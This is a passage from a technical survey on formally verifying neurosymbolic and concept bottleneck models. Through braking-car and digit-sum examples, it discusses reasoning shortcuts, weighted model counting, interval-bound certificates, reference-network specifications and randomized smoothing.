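| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

About 41 per cent of the test images show a 0 or a 1, so the systems with that score had probably learned those two digits and misread the other three. With five sums, the two versions of NeurASP score 56 points apart, although they differ only in how the rules are written. A solver's proof that the assignment is unique therefore applies only to the best possible result of training, so an engineer still has to test what the network learned.

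### Models that report their uncertainty

If the ambiguity cannot be removed, a model's concept probabilities can at least reflect it. The bears method trains several encoders, usually five to ten, and rewards them for finding different solutions that all give correct answers. It then averages their predictions. In the braking car example, one encoder might learn the two concepts correctly while another swaps them. For an image with only a red light, averaging these two encoders gives both concepts a probability of 0.5. If the system also had a "green light" concept on which the encoders agreed, that concept's probability would stay close to 0 or 1.

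Such a model has to represent how the concepts depend on each other. If it treated the two probabilities of 0.5 as independent, it would give a 25 per cent chance to "neither" and might accelerate at the red light. The average of the two encoders avoids this because each encoder outputs exactly one reason to brake. Another method, NeSyDM, represents such dependencies with a single model that fills in the concepts step by step.

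Marconato and colleagues report that bears made concept uncertainty more informative than other ensemble-like methods did, and that NeSyDM matched or improved on it. Neither method needs concept labels, but both take more computation than a single ordinary encoder. People can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label. Agreement between the encoders is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

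This uncertainty limits what a planner can safely do. An ambulance that brakes whenever "car in front" has a probability of 0.5 or more would no longer hit the car, but it would also stop at every red light, so the emergency rule would not help it.

### What a contract can rely on

The theorem "the car brakes whenever the encoder reports a red light or a car in front" holds for the correct encoder and for all 26 shortcuts, so it can hold even when every concept has the wrong meaning.

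Correct braking decisions support only a weaker contract for the encoder, which says that at least one of the two reports is positive exactly when there is a red light or a car in front. All 27 encoders satisfy this contract, and it is enough for the everyday planner. The ambulance's planner needs each report to be correct. Engineers might accept the encoder under a written contract that says both reports match the road, because the car has always braked correctly. They could then install an emergency planner with a valid proof, and the ambulance would still drive into the car ahead.

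A rule of the form "if A, then B" can also fail because a system can satisfy it by never reporting A. Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from all images of 6 and instead gave several systems the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. Semantic Loss never classified the rotated test images as 9, so it always satisfied the rule, but it recognised none of the 6s. MatLP recognised 92 per cent of them. A contract has the same weakness if the component being verified also reports whether the assumption holds.

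A reasoning shortcut differs from leakage, in which a concept value is correct but carries extra information. The swapped encoder can output exact zeros and ones that carry no extra information, so rounding does not correct it. Comparing its outputs with the labels on a few images would expose the swap, since it is wrong about every image that shows only a red light or only a car. The same comparison can miss leakage because the concept values match the labels.

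## Verifying a network and a logical reasoner together

In the braking system trained without concept labels, a reasoner adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply braking. A small change to the camera image can shift each of those probabilities, and with them the reasoner's answer. To prove that the answer stays above some threshold, an engineer has to bound the networks and the reasoner together. Manginas and colleagues do this by rewriting the reasoner as a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications. A neural network already consists largely of such steps, so they attach the series to the networks' outputs and run an ordinary network verifier on the result.

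### Weighted model counting

In their version of the braking car, one network estimates the probability of a red light and the probability of a car in front. The other outputs probabilities for braking and accelerating that sum to 1.

The reasoner computes the probability that these outputs obey the braking rule and the rule that the car accelerates exactly when it does not brake. Its method, weighted model counting, finds every combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula φ, computes the probability of each combination and adds them up:

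WMC(φ) = Σ ∏ p(v) ∏ (1 − p(v))

The sum runs over the satisfying combinations. The first product covers the variables that are true in a combination, and the second covers those that are false.

Suppose the networks give probabilities of 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. Five combinations obey the rules. The car brakes in four of them, which cover every combination of light and traffic, so their total probability is 0.7. In the fifth, the light is not red, there is no car in front and the car accelerates, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.024. The probability that the rules are obeyed is therefore 0.724.

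This calculation treats braking and accelerating as one choice. With four separate variables, the formula would treat "brakes" and "does not accelerate" as independent events and multiply 0.7 by 0.7. The total would then be 0.497, so the image would fail Manginas and colleagues' test, which requires more than 0.5.

### Compiling the rules

Listing the combinations soon becomes impractical as a formula grows. Counting those that satisfy it is the standard hard problem in the complexity class #P, and weighted model counting is at least as hard. Engineers therefore compile the formula into a circuit once and reuse it for every image. In the circuit, multiplication replaces "and", addition replaces "or", and subtraction from 1 replaces "not".

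These replacements give correct probabilities only if the formula has a special form. For "red light or car in front", adding 0.6 and 0.8 gives 1.4, which is too high because it counts the case with both twice. The compiler has to rewrite the condition as "a red light, or no red light and a car in front". These alternatives cannot both be true, so adding their probabilities gives the correct result, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Finding such a form is the computationally demanding step. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that the resulting circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula.

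The braking rules compile to a small circuit:

p = (1 − car)(1 − red) · accelerate + brake

If the compiler makes a mistake, the verifier proves a result about the wrong rule. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) addresses this risk for rules written in OWL 2 DL, a standard language for describing categories and their relations. It includes a proof, checked by the theorem prover Lean, that the compiled circuit's weighted count equals the probability the rules define.

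### Bounds for the braking rule

Suppose that, over all permitted changes to the image, red lies between 0.5 and 0.7, car between 0.7 and 0.9, and brake between 0.6 and 0.8. Since accelerate equals 1 − brake, p rises with brake and falls as red or car rises. Its exact limits are therefore:

- lowest: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.612
- highest: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.83

Interval arithmetic treats accelerate as a separate number between 0.2 and 0.4, which gives wider limits:

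- lowest: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.606
- highest: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.86

The upper limit combines a 0.8 probability of braking with a 0.4 probability of accelerating, which add up to 1.2.

The difference is small here, but it can decide whether a proof succeeds. If the road is clear, with red and car both between 0 and 0.1 and brake between 0.1 and 0.6, the true minimum is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.829. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.424, which is below 0.5, and an upper limit of 1.5.

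In this case an engineer can fix the problem by rewriting the circuit:

p = 1 − accelerate · (1 − (1 − car)(1 − red))

The outputs break the rules only if the car accelerates when there is a reason to brake, and this version subtracts the probability of that event from 1. Each variable now appears once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact limits. Many larger rules can't be rewritten so that each variable appears only once.

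### The cost of exact bounds

A circuit's output changes linearly with each input when the others are held fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur at corners, where every input is at one end of its range. A circuit with n inputs has 2^n corners. A circuit that adds five digits has 50 input probabilities, ten for each digit, and so about 10^15 corners.

For the braking rule, it is obvious which corner gives the minimum. It is less obvious for the rule "exactly one of a and b is true", whose probability is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), because raising a raises this probability if b is below 0.5 and lowers it if b is above 0.5. In a large rule with many such interactions, a solver may have to search exponentially many corners.

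Without a compiled circuit, evaluating even one corner requires a weighted model count. Manginas and colleagues conclude that computing exact bounds from the formula is NP^#P-hard, meaning roughly that it is as hard as a search in which checking each candidate requires solving a counting problem. The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), states that a yes-or-no version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NP^PP. PP includes questions such as whether more than half of all combinations satisfy a formula.

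Compiling the formula in advance removes the counting from the search. The engineer solves one #P-hard problem at the start, and then an NP-hard problem for each image.

### Running an ordinary verifier

Manginas and colleagues avoid the remaining search by accepting looser bounds. They export the two networks and the circuit as a single file in ONNX, a common format for neural networks. They run auto_LiRPA, an existing verification tool, on this file, using interval arithmetic throughout. The tool starts with a range for every pixel value and returns a range for p. An image counts as robust if the lower end of the range for p is above 0.5.

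This threshold does not guarantee that the most likely outputs obey the rules. If red is 0.7, car is 0 and accelerate is 0.6, the most likely outputs are "red light" and "accelerate", which break the braking rule, but p is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.58. A threshold of 0.75 would guarantee that they obey this rule. If the most likely outputs break it, accelerate is above 0.5 and so is red or car, so the probability of breaking the rule is above 0.25 and p is below 0.75.

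### Adding up digits

The first experiment tests how well the method scales as the reasoner grows. A network that classifies single handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy supplies probabilities to a circuit, which computes the probability of each possible sum. Manginas and colleagues varied the number of digits from two to six and allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. They compared their method with a hybrid that uses interval arithmetic for the network and an optimisation solver, Gurobi, for exact bounds through the circuit.

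The table gives results for ε = 0.001. The width is the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of the correct sum.

| | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, intervals throughout (per cent) | 90.60 | 86.11 | 81.21 | 76.67 |
| Certified, exact solver for the circuit (per cent) | 90.60 | 86.17 | 81.33 | 78.31 |
| Width, intervals throughout | 0.111 | 0.159 | 0.202 | 0.242 |
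| Width, exact solver for the circuit | 0.110 | 0.157 | 0.198 | 0.197 |

With five digits, using interval arithmetic in the circuit instead of the exact solver lowers the share of certified examples by only 1.6 percentage points. The share falls much more from two digits to five with both methods, and most of that decline could come from the digit network. If a verifier could certify 95.2 per cent of single digits, and a sum needed a certificate for every digit in it, the certified shares for two, three, four and five digits would be 90.6, 86.3, 82.1 and 78.2 per cent, close to the results with the exact solver.

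The difference in running time is much larger. Each combination of digit count and ε had a limit of 72 hours. The interval method ran on a single thread and finished all 15 combinations, so it took less than three minutes per example even with six digits. The hybrid's solver could use up to 1,024 threads, but at ε = 0.01 it finished no examples with five or six digits, and at ε = 0.001 it finished fewer than 5 per cent of the six-digit examples. Marabou, an exact network verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

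### Rules too large to compile

The interval method still needs a compiled circuit. For some rules the full circuit is too large to build, but a partial one can be enough for a proof. AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes circuits that leave out some of the satisfying combinations. Since every combination adds a probability of at least 0, the partial circuit gives a lower bound on the true count. If an engineer drops the clear-road case from the braking circuit, the remaining bound is p ≥ brake. With brake between 0.6 and 0.8, this is enough to certify the image. On a clear road where the car accelerates, brake is close to 0, so the bound is too low to prove anything.

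AIhub describes this work as a way to train networks. A single partial circuit can give accurate probabilities but still push training in the wrong direction, so the method combines lower and upper bounds. Marra and colleagues point to counting algorithms that keep tightening guaranteed lower and upper bounds until they reach the required precision or run out of time. For a certificate, such an algorithm could stop as soon as the lower bound passed the threshold.

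*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) approximates the count by compressing parts of the calculation. Across six tasks, including Sudoku and arithmetic, its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods. To use such an estimate in a proof, an engineer would also need a guaranteed bound on its error.

An earlier paper, *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022), computes bounds when a circuit's probabilities are known only as ranges. Its method drops some of the constraints that link these probabilities, much as interval arithmetic ignores the link between braking and accelerating. The bounds are guaranteed and comparable in precision to those from specialised methods, and the method scales better to large problems.

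### Road scenes

For the second experiment, Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds from 22 dashboard videos and kept those in which the car's behaviour obeyed the braking rules. This left 3,143 images of 240 by 320 pixels, each with 230,400 colour values. They trained the two six-layer networks on 80 per cent of the images. The object detector was 97.2 per cent accurate on the remaining images, and the action network was 96.3 per cent accurate.

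| Largest change to each pixel value (ε) | Images certified, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 |

Each image took about 0.09 seconds at every ε.

These changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale is about 0.004. The method therefore certifies only 6 per cent of images for changes of an eighth of a step, and none for changes of a quarter of a step. If the camera stores colours in whole steps, all the tested distances are too small for the certificates to cover any other image it could record.

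Most of the lost precision comes from the networks, not the logical rules. The circuit has only a few operations, and Manginas and colleagues report that computing exact bounds through it barely changed the results. Suppose the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to 5. Each layer can then make a range five times wider, and six layers can make it 15,625 times wider. At ε = 0.0005, a pixel range of 0.001 could grow to about 16 in the final score, enough to take a probability from below 0.001 to above 0.999. At ε = 0.00001, the final range would be only about 0.3.

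*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which verifies networks for wireless transmission, describes interval arithmetic as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods and notes that its bounds often become useless in deep networks. Many of the certificates may therefore have failed because the bounds were too wide, rather than because the changes would make the car break the rules.

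Manginas and colleagues suggest using tighter bounding methods and training the networks to be easier to certify. They expect such training to allow certificates for substantially larger changes.

### Consistent outputs can still be wrong

A certificate from this method means that p stays above 0.5 for every image within ε of the original, so the predicted action probably remains consistent with the predicted objects, though these predictions may still be wrong about the actual road.

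Suppose the image shows a red light, but the detector gives it a probability of only 0.02. If car is 0.01 and accelerate is 0.98, then

p = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 ≈ 0.97

The car is about to run a red light, yet the outputs are almost certain to obey the rules, as measured by the probability p. If the detector improved and gave the red light a probability of 0.99 while the action stayed the same, p would fall to about 0.03. An action network that always brakes would score even higher on this test, because p is 1 whenever brake is 1.

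An engineer could connect the certificate to images of the road by adding an ordinary robustness certificate for the detector, proving that its score for red stays above 0.5 for every image within ε of a labelled red-light photograph.

Marra and colleagues argue that a formal guarantee covers what the user wants only if the model gives the symbols their intended meanings. In their example, a network reads three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0. Such a network would also pass the robustness test perfectly, because changing the images never changes its output.

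### Rules that correct the predictions

In the road experiment, the reasoner only checks the networks' outputs. A reasoner can also use rules to change a prediction, which may make errors in one network matter less. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one network that detects cats and another that detects animals. Every cat is an animal, so an attacker who wants the system to report a cat may have to fool both networks.

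A simplified version with a strict rule shows how much this can help. Suppose the animal network gives "animal" a probability of 0.1, and an attacker raises the cat network's output from a low value to 0.6. The rule excludes "cat but not animal", which leaves 0.06 for "cat and animal" and 0.4 for "not a cat". The corrected probability of a cat is therefore 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13. The attacker would have to raise the cat network's output above 0.91, instead of 0.5, to make "cat" the more likely answer.

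Yang and colleagues split the proof into two parts, as in a contract. The first part bounds how much each network's probability can change, and the second uses those bounds to limit the change in the reasoner's final answer. They prove that checking the second part is at least as hard as counting, which is #P-hard for the general type of reasoner they use. For image classification with a family tree of primates, they report certified robustness above 50 per cent when an attacker changes the input to half of the networks. The input change was limited to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. By this measure, changing every value by 0.001 in an image as large as the road scenes would give a total change of 0.48.

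Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, give a simpler bound for systems that pass concept probabilities to a probabilistic circuit. If the concepts are independent given the image, the final probabilities can change by at most the sum of the changes in the concept probabilities. Each final probability is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, and the concept probabilities determine the weights, so it cannot change more than the weights do.

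The same argument applies to the braking example. Red, car and brake can each move by 0.1 from their starting values, so p can move by at most 0.3 from 0.724. This gives a lower limit of 0.424, which is well below the exact minimum of 0.612 and too low for a certificate. An engineer can compute the bound without analysing the circuit, but it weakens as the number of concepts grows. With 112 concepts that can each move by 0.01, the limit on the change is 1.12, which is useless because a probability can never change by more than 1.

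Chen and Zhao also propose a design that tolerates some wrong concepts. A no-entry sign, for example, is red and round with a slash. If an attack changes "red" to "blue" and no known sign has that combination, the system assigns the result to the nearest known sign. It can correct one wrong concept this way when any two classes differ in at least three concepts. Their models withstood three types of attack better than other concept bottleneck models, although surviving attempted attacks is weaker evidence than a proof. The design cannot help the braking car, because every combination of "red light" and "car in front" can occur on a real road, so changing either concept produces another valid combination.

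## Whether a concept bottleneck removes the verification problem or moves it

The theorem about the braking car's label predictor takes only a few multiplications to prove, because it concerns three numbers rather than images. To conclude that the car stops at red lights, an engineer still has to show that the concept encoder's value for "red" matches the actual lights. One can therefore argue that a concept bottleneck only moves the verification problem to the concept encoder.

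### The relocation argument

The argument has three steps:

1. A requirement about the world implies a claim about the concept encoder. The car brakes at red lights only if the encoder g turns images of red lights into concept values that make the label predictor f brake.
2. Nobody can write that claim over pixels without first defining "red light" over pixels.
3. The encoder holds nearly all the network's parameters, so proving something about it is about as hard as proving something about a network without a bottleneck.

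ResNet18, a standard image network, has about 11 million parameters. If its last layer takes 512 numbers and outputs a score for each of ten classes, that layer has only 5,130 of them.

The argument holds for most requirements that concern the road, because a proof about f alone cannot establish them. But the claim about the encoder can be narrower than the original problem, and engineers can support parts of it without a full proof.

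### When a requirement involves the encoder

The car in the earlier example brakes when 4·red + 3·car − 2·clear is greater than 1. "The car brakes at every red light" therefore means that every image of a red light leads to concept values that satisfy this inequality. The encoder g can miss the light and the car will still brake if g reports a car in front and no clear road. The engineer still has to verify this claim about g, unless f brakes for every possible set of concept values.

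Some requirements concern only how f uses the concepts. Since red has a positive weight, raising it can never lower the car's brake score, whatever the encoder does. If a linear loan score gives the concept "applicant is female" a weight of zero, changing that value alone never changes the score. Other concepts may still carry the same information through leakage, so the zero weight doesn't prove that the score is fair.

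A proof about f also helps engineers find faults. Suppose the car runs a red light and its log shows red = 0.2. If the software matches the proof, f did what its contract required, and the engineers can look for the fault in the encoder. They still have to find out what the encoder responded to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) found that many concept predictors change their output when irrelevant parts of the image change. For example, a predictor for "red fruit" might respond to the fruit bowl.

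The interface also saves work when many rules use the same concepts. Given 20 rules about red lights and cars, engineers can justify one encoder contract and check 20 small properties of f, instead of proving 20 properties of the full network and repeating the proofs after retraining. But the contract has to be strong enough for all 20 rules, because an encoder can be good enough for one rule and dangerous under another, as in the example of the ambulance with swapped concepts.

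### Using another network as the definition

The proposal to define a stop sign with a second network comes from Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. For a network N that controls a car and a reference network r that detects stop signs, the specification is:

if r(x) = "yes", then N(x) = "decelerate"

Both networks take the same image x as input. The verifier encodes them together as constraints and searches for an image on which r outputs "yes" and N does not slow the car. This specification is a precise statement about pixels, so the second step of the relocation argument is too strong. But the meaning of "stop sign" in the specification depends on what r learned.

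A successful proof means that r also misses every stop sign N ignores, so N's miss rate cannot exceed r's. If tests show that r misses 2 per cent of stop signs on some kind of road, N ignores at most 2 per cent of them there. Engineers could therefore test one reference network thoroughly and use it to check many controllers. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, might supply these networks.

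They also advise training the reference network r on different data from N, and preferably giving it a different architecture. If both networks had learned to overlook signs covered in snow, the proof could succeed even though the car would drive past those signs. A reference network that recognized those signs would make the proof fail and produce a counterexample.

The verifier has to handle the reference network r as well as the classifier N, which limits how good r can be. In the traffic-sign experiments, the images were 16 by 16 pixels, the classifiers had 36 hidden neurons and the reference networks had 15. The verifier proved that whenever the reference network detected a class, the classifier gave that class. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic signs explains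 the difference. A classifier would also pass if its reference network never detected anything, so engineers need to test the reference network on known signs.

Reference networks can also define which images count as realistic. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually reproduces images like those it was trained on better than other images. Xie and colleagues restricted one property of their digit classifiers to inputs that an autoencoder reproduced closely. The counterexamples, which had often looked like random noise without the restriction, were then much closer to real digits and so more useful for debugging.

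### Concepts from a vision-language model

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take their definitions from the vision-language model CLIP. Their specification language, Con_spec, can express rules such as:

if the network predicts "truck", then wheels > ears

CLIP turns images and captions into vectors of 512 numbers. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the average vector of captions about that concept, so an image matches "wheels" more strongly than "ears" when its cosine with the "wheels" vector is larger. To apply this to ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues learned a linear map from its internal vectors to CLIP's.

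The comparison is easy to verify. If z is the image's vector after this map, and q₁ and q₂ are the caption vectors scaled to length 1, the rule requires

(z · q₁)/‖z‖ > (z · q₂)/‖z‖

The length ‖z‖ cancels, leaving a linear inequality. The predicted class also depends on ResNet18's internal vector through a single linear layer, so a solver can check each rule in a few seconds.

Mangal and colleagues prove that, for a given set of internal vectors, checking this last layer is enough. Both sides of the rule use the encoder's output, so they avoid having to verify the encoder, but an encoder error can affect both sides in the same way. ResNet18 classified one photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph itself correctly, but classified ResNet18's translated vector as a ship. A rule linking "ship" to the concepts of a ship could therefore hold for this photograph of a plane.

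Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept map, which they checked statistically. They also found that the properties held only in small regions of the internal vectors. In three of the 21 narrowest regions tested for trucks and cars, no rule failed, but each of those regions contained only one point.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that CLIP can be imprecise about similar terms, such as "circle" and "octagon", a difference that matters for stop signs. They also object that separate reference networks take effort to train. They instead use small linear classifiers to read concepts from the tested network's own hidden layers. This takes less effort, but the definition of each concept again depends on the network being checked.

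### Partial proofs about the encoder

The encoder's size makes proofs difficult but does not rule them out. A robustness certificate around a labelled photograph of a red light can show that red stays above 0.75. Together with the theorem about f, this proves that the car brakes for every image in the certified region. That region may be small, however, as the road-scene certificates show.

Splitting the proof at the concepts can make it fail where a proof about the whole network could succeed. Suppose small changes to an image can raise red from 0.7 to 0.9 and clear from 0.1 to 0.95, always together, while car stays at 0. The brake score minus the accelerate score then falls from 1.6 to 0.7, so the decision is always to brake. But if the contract gives only the two ranges, the split proof has to allow red = 0.7 with clear = 0.95, where the difference is −0.1, so it can't certify braking.

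Raman and colleagues' work suggests another property that needs no definition of a red light over pixels. If someone draws a box around the light in a photograph, the prediction should not change much when pixels outside the box change. For an image x and a concept j, they measure

max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

over all images x′ that match x inside the box. Searching for harmful changes gives a lower limit on this maximum, while a verifier could in principle give an upper limit. With most of the pixels free to change, the verifier's limit would probably be too loose to use, so the engineer might have to restrict the changes further.

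This property works for a visible red light because the light stays in the picture when other parts of the image change. It doesn't work for "no red light", because a light could appear anywhere in the image. Satisfying the property also doesn't prove that the encoder recognises red lights, since an encoder that always outputs the same value would satisfy it.

### How errors add up over many concepts

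When engineers cannot prove a contract for the encoder, they can measure how often it holds. As with the 27 Sudoku concepts, small error rates add up when a contract requires every concept to be right. If an encoder got each of the 112 bird concepts right for 97 per cent of images, and its errors were independent, the probability that all 112 are right would be

0.97¹¹² ≈ 0.033

or about 3.3 per cent. Real errors are often related. An encoder that mistakes one species for another may get many concepts wrong in the same photograph, which leaves more photographs with no errors at all.

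By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate error probabilities, however the errors are related. Here the sum is 112 × 0.03 = 3.36, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. For the union bound to guarantee that all 112 concepts are right for 95 per cent of images, each concept's error rate would have to be below 0.045 per cent.

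A contract should therefore cover only the concepts that the requirement uses. The braking theorem holds for any values of car and clear between 0 and 1, so it already covers every error the encoder can make about them, and the encoder's contract only has to cover red. If a requirement uses two concepts, each predicted with 97 per cent accuracy, the union bound guarantees that both are right for at least 94 per cent of images, but with 34 such concepts it guarantees nothing. Requirements that depend on many concepts, such as choosing the correct bird species, therefore benefit much less from this approach.

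The contract also has to specify the kind of error. If 3 per cent of images show a red light, an encoder that never reports one is still 97 per cent accurate. For braking, the relevant figure is how often the encoder sets red to 0.75 or lower when a red light is present. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens less than once in 1,000 such images, an engineer would need to test about 3,000 independent images of red lights with no misses. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the sample.

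### Measured error rates in a system proof

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that a contract-based proof cannot tell engineers how safe a system is when the network breaks its contract. Their method uses measured error rates instead:

1. For each true state of the system, they run the network on a set of sensor readings and count how often it gives each answer. If it reports 970 of 1,000 red lights, the probability of a report is 0.97.
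2. They combine these probabilities with models of the controller and the vehicle. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.
3. They compute the probability that the chain reaches an error state, such as an aircraft straying too far from the centre line.

The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size, but the data have to match the operating conditions. TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides aircraft on taxiways, estimated their heading correctly for 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. An equal mixture would give about 73 per cent, which is not accurate for either condition. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each condition and combine them. If a bright stretch has a 1 per cent chance of an error and the dark stretch after it has a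 10 per cent chance, the chance of an error over both is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9 per cent. They also give rules for bounding this chance when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance.

The chain draws a new perception error at each step, but real errors may persist from one frame to the next. Suppose the encoder misses 3 per cent of red lights. If its errors were independent between frames, it would miss the same light in five consecutive frames about once in 40 million times. If it missed the light because the lamp was faded, it might miss it in all five frames, so the probability of five misses could be as high as 3 per cent. The calculation would be correct for the chain in both cases, but the chain would describe the real system only if the errors were independent.

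### Whether a bottleneck makes the encoder more stable

The argument that a concept bottleneck moves the verification problem rather than removing it would be weaker if training a network to predict concepts also made it more stable. Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether it does.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for tiny image changes that altered the predicted concepts but not the label. They drew 500 test images from each dataset and left out those that the model already handled badly. The table shows how often they removed a concept from the model's predictions for a bird photograph, or changed a predicted knee concept by a large amount.

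| Model or test | Birds, per cent | Knee X-rays, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential training | 56 | 54 |
| Training that includes altered images | 23 | 1 |
| Joint training, changes aimed only at the label | 1 | 0 |

A test of only the final label can miss this instability. In the knee example, the predicted value for bone spurs becomes very high while the overall grade stays the same, which could lead a doctor to treat a problem that doesn't exist.

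*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that bottleneck models in a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues predicted labels more accurately than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this result is compatible with that of Sinha and colleagues, who measured changes in concepts rather than labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared the designs directly using an image generator, which turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. They could move the code a small distance or flip a named concept, such as wing colour, before the generator produced the picture. An ordinary classifier and a bottleneck model, both built on the same pretrained ResNet-50, then classified the picture. Each test used five random sets of 200 pictures on which the two models initially agreed. The table shows how often each model's labels for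 bird pictures changed.

| Change before drawing the picture | Ordinary classifier, per cent | Bottleneck model, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Code moved by up to 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Code moved by up to 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| One of 15 concepts flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Five of 15 concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 |

The bottleneck model was slightly less stable in every row, but only the difference for five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several changes. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily separated classes of animals and vehicles, both models changed fewer than 1 per cent of their labels after five flips.

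### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates with randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy version and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common class has probability p_A and the next has p_B, the answer cannot change within a distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

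Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.10, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. The method only requires running the network, so it works for large networks. Zhang and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 1,000 samples, and each certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence.

With σ = 0.10, the average certified distance for bird pictures was 0.103 for the ordinary classifier and 0.092 for the bottleneck model. On RIVAL-10, both averaged 0.246, close to the maximum that can be certified with 1,000 samples, so the RIVAL-10 test could not show which model was more stable.

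To handle flipped concepts, the noise flips each concept with probability ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the most common class wins 94.4 per cent of the votes. In the worst case, the 5.6 per cent of votes it loses all fall among the 10 per cent of samples where the noise flipped one particular concept, so the class wins 44 per cent of those samples. If someone then flips that concept in the input to the noise, samples with the flipped value rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the total. The class's share falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44, or about one half. A class with a share below 94.4 per cent may therefore lose after a single flip.

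On the bird pictures, the average certificate at this noise level covered 0.002 flips for the ordinary classifier and 0.001 for the bottleneck model. Almost no picture had a guarantee against even one flipped concept. On RIVAL-10, with ρ = 0.2, the average certificate for both models covered about three flips out of 18 concepts.

These certificates differ from a contract for the encoder. They cover the majority vote over noisy pictures, so the running system would have to use that vote too. They limit changes to the generator's code or concepts rather than to pixels in a camera image, and they do not show that the encoder's predictions are correct. Stability under concept flips can even be undesirable, because the car's action often should change when "red light present" changes from true to false.

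The results also depended on the task and the underlying network. After Zhang and colleagues added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10 and moved the code by up to 0.3, the ordinary ResNet-50 classifier changed 8.0 per cent of its labels and the bottleneck version changed 6.1 per cent. With DenseNet-161, the bottleneck version changed more labels than the ordinary classifier, 10.0 per cent compared with 6.7 per cent. Under deliberate attacks on the bird models, the bottleneck was more robust to changes in the code but less robust to changes in the concepts.

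Engineers cannot assume that an encoder is stable just because it predicts named concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested only bottlenecks added to already trained networks, so models trained with concepts from the start may behave differently.

### Two meanings of "verifiable"

Some papers call a bottleneck model verifiable because a person can inspect how it detects each concept. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* builds its concept encoder on the internal code of an image generator. To show where the model found a concept, the method strengthens or weakens that concept in the code by increasing amounts, generates an image at each step and marks the pixels that change consistently. A doctor can then check whether the pixels marked for a concept on a chest X-ray are in the right part of the lung.

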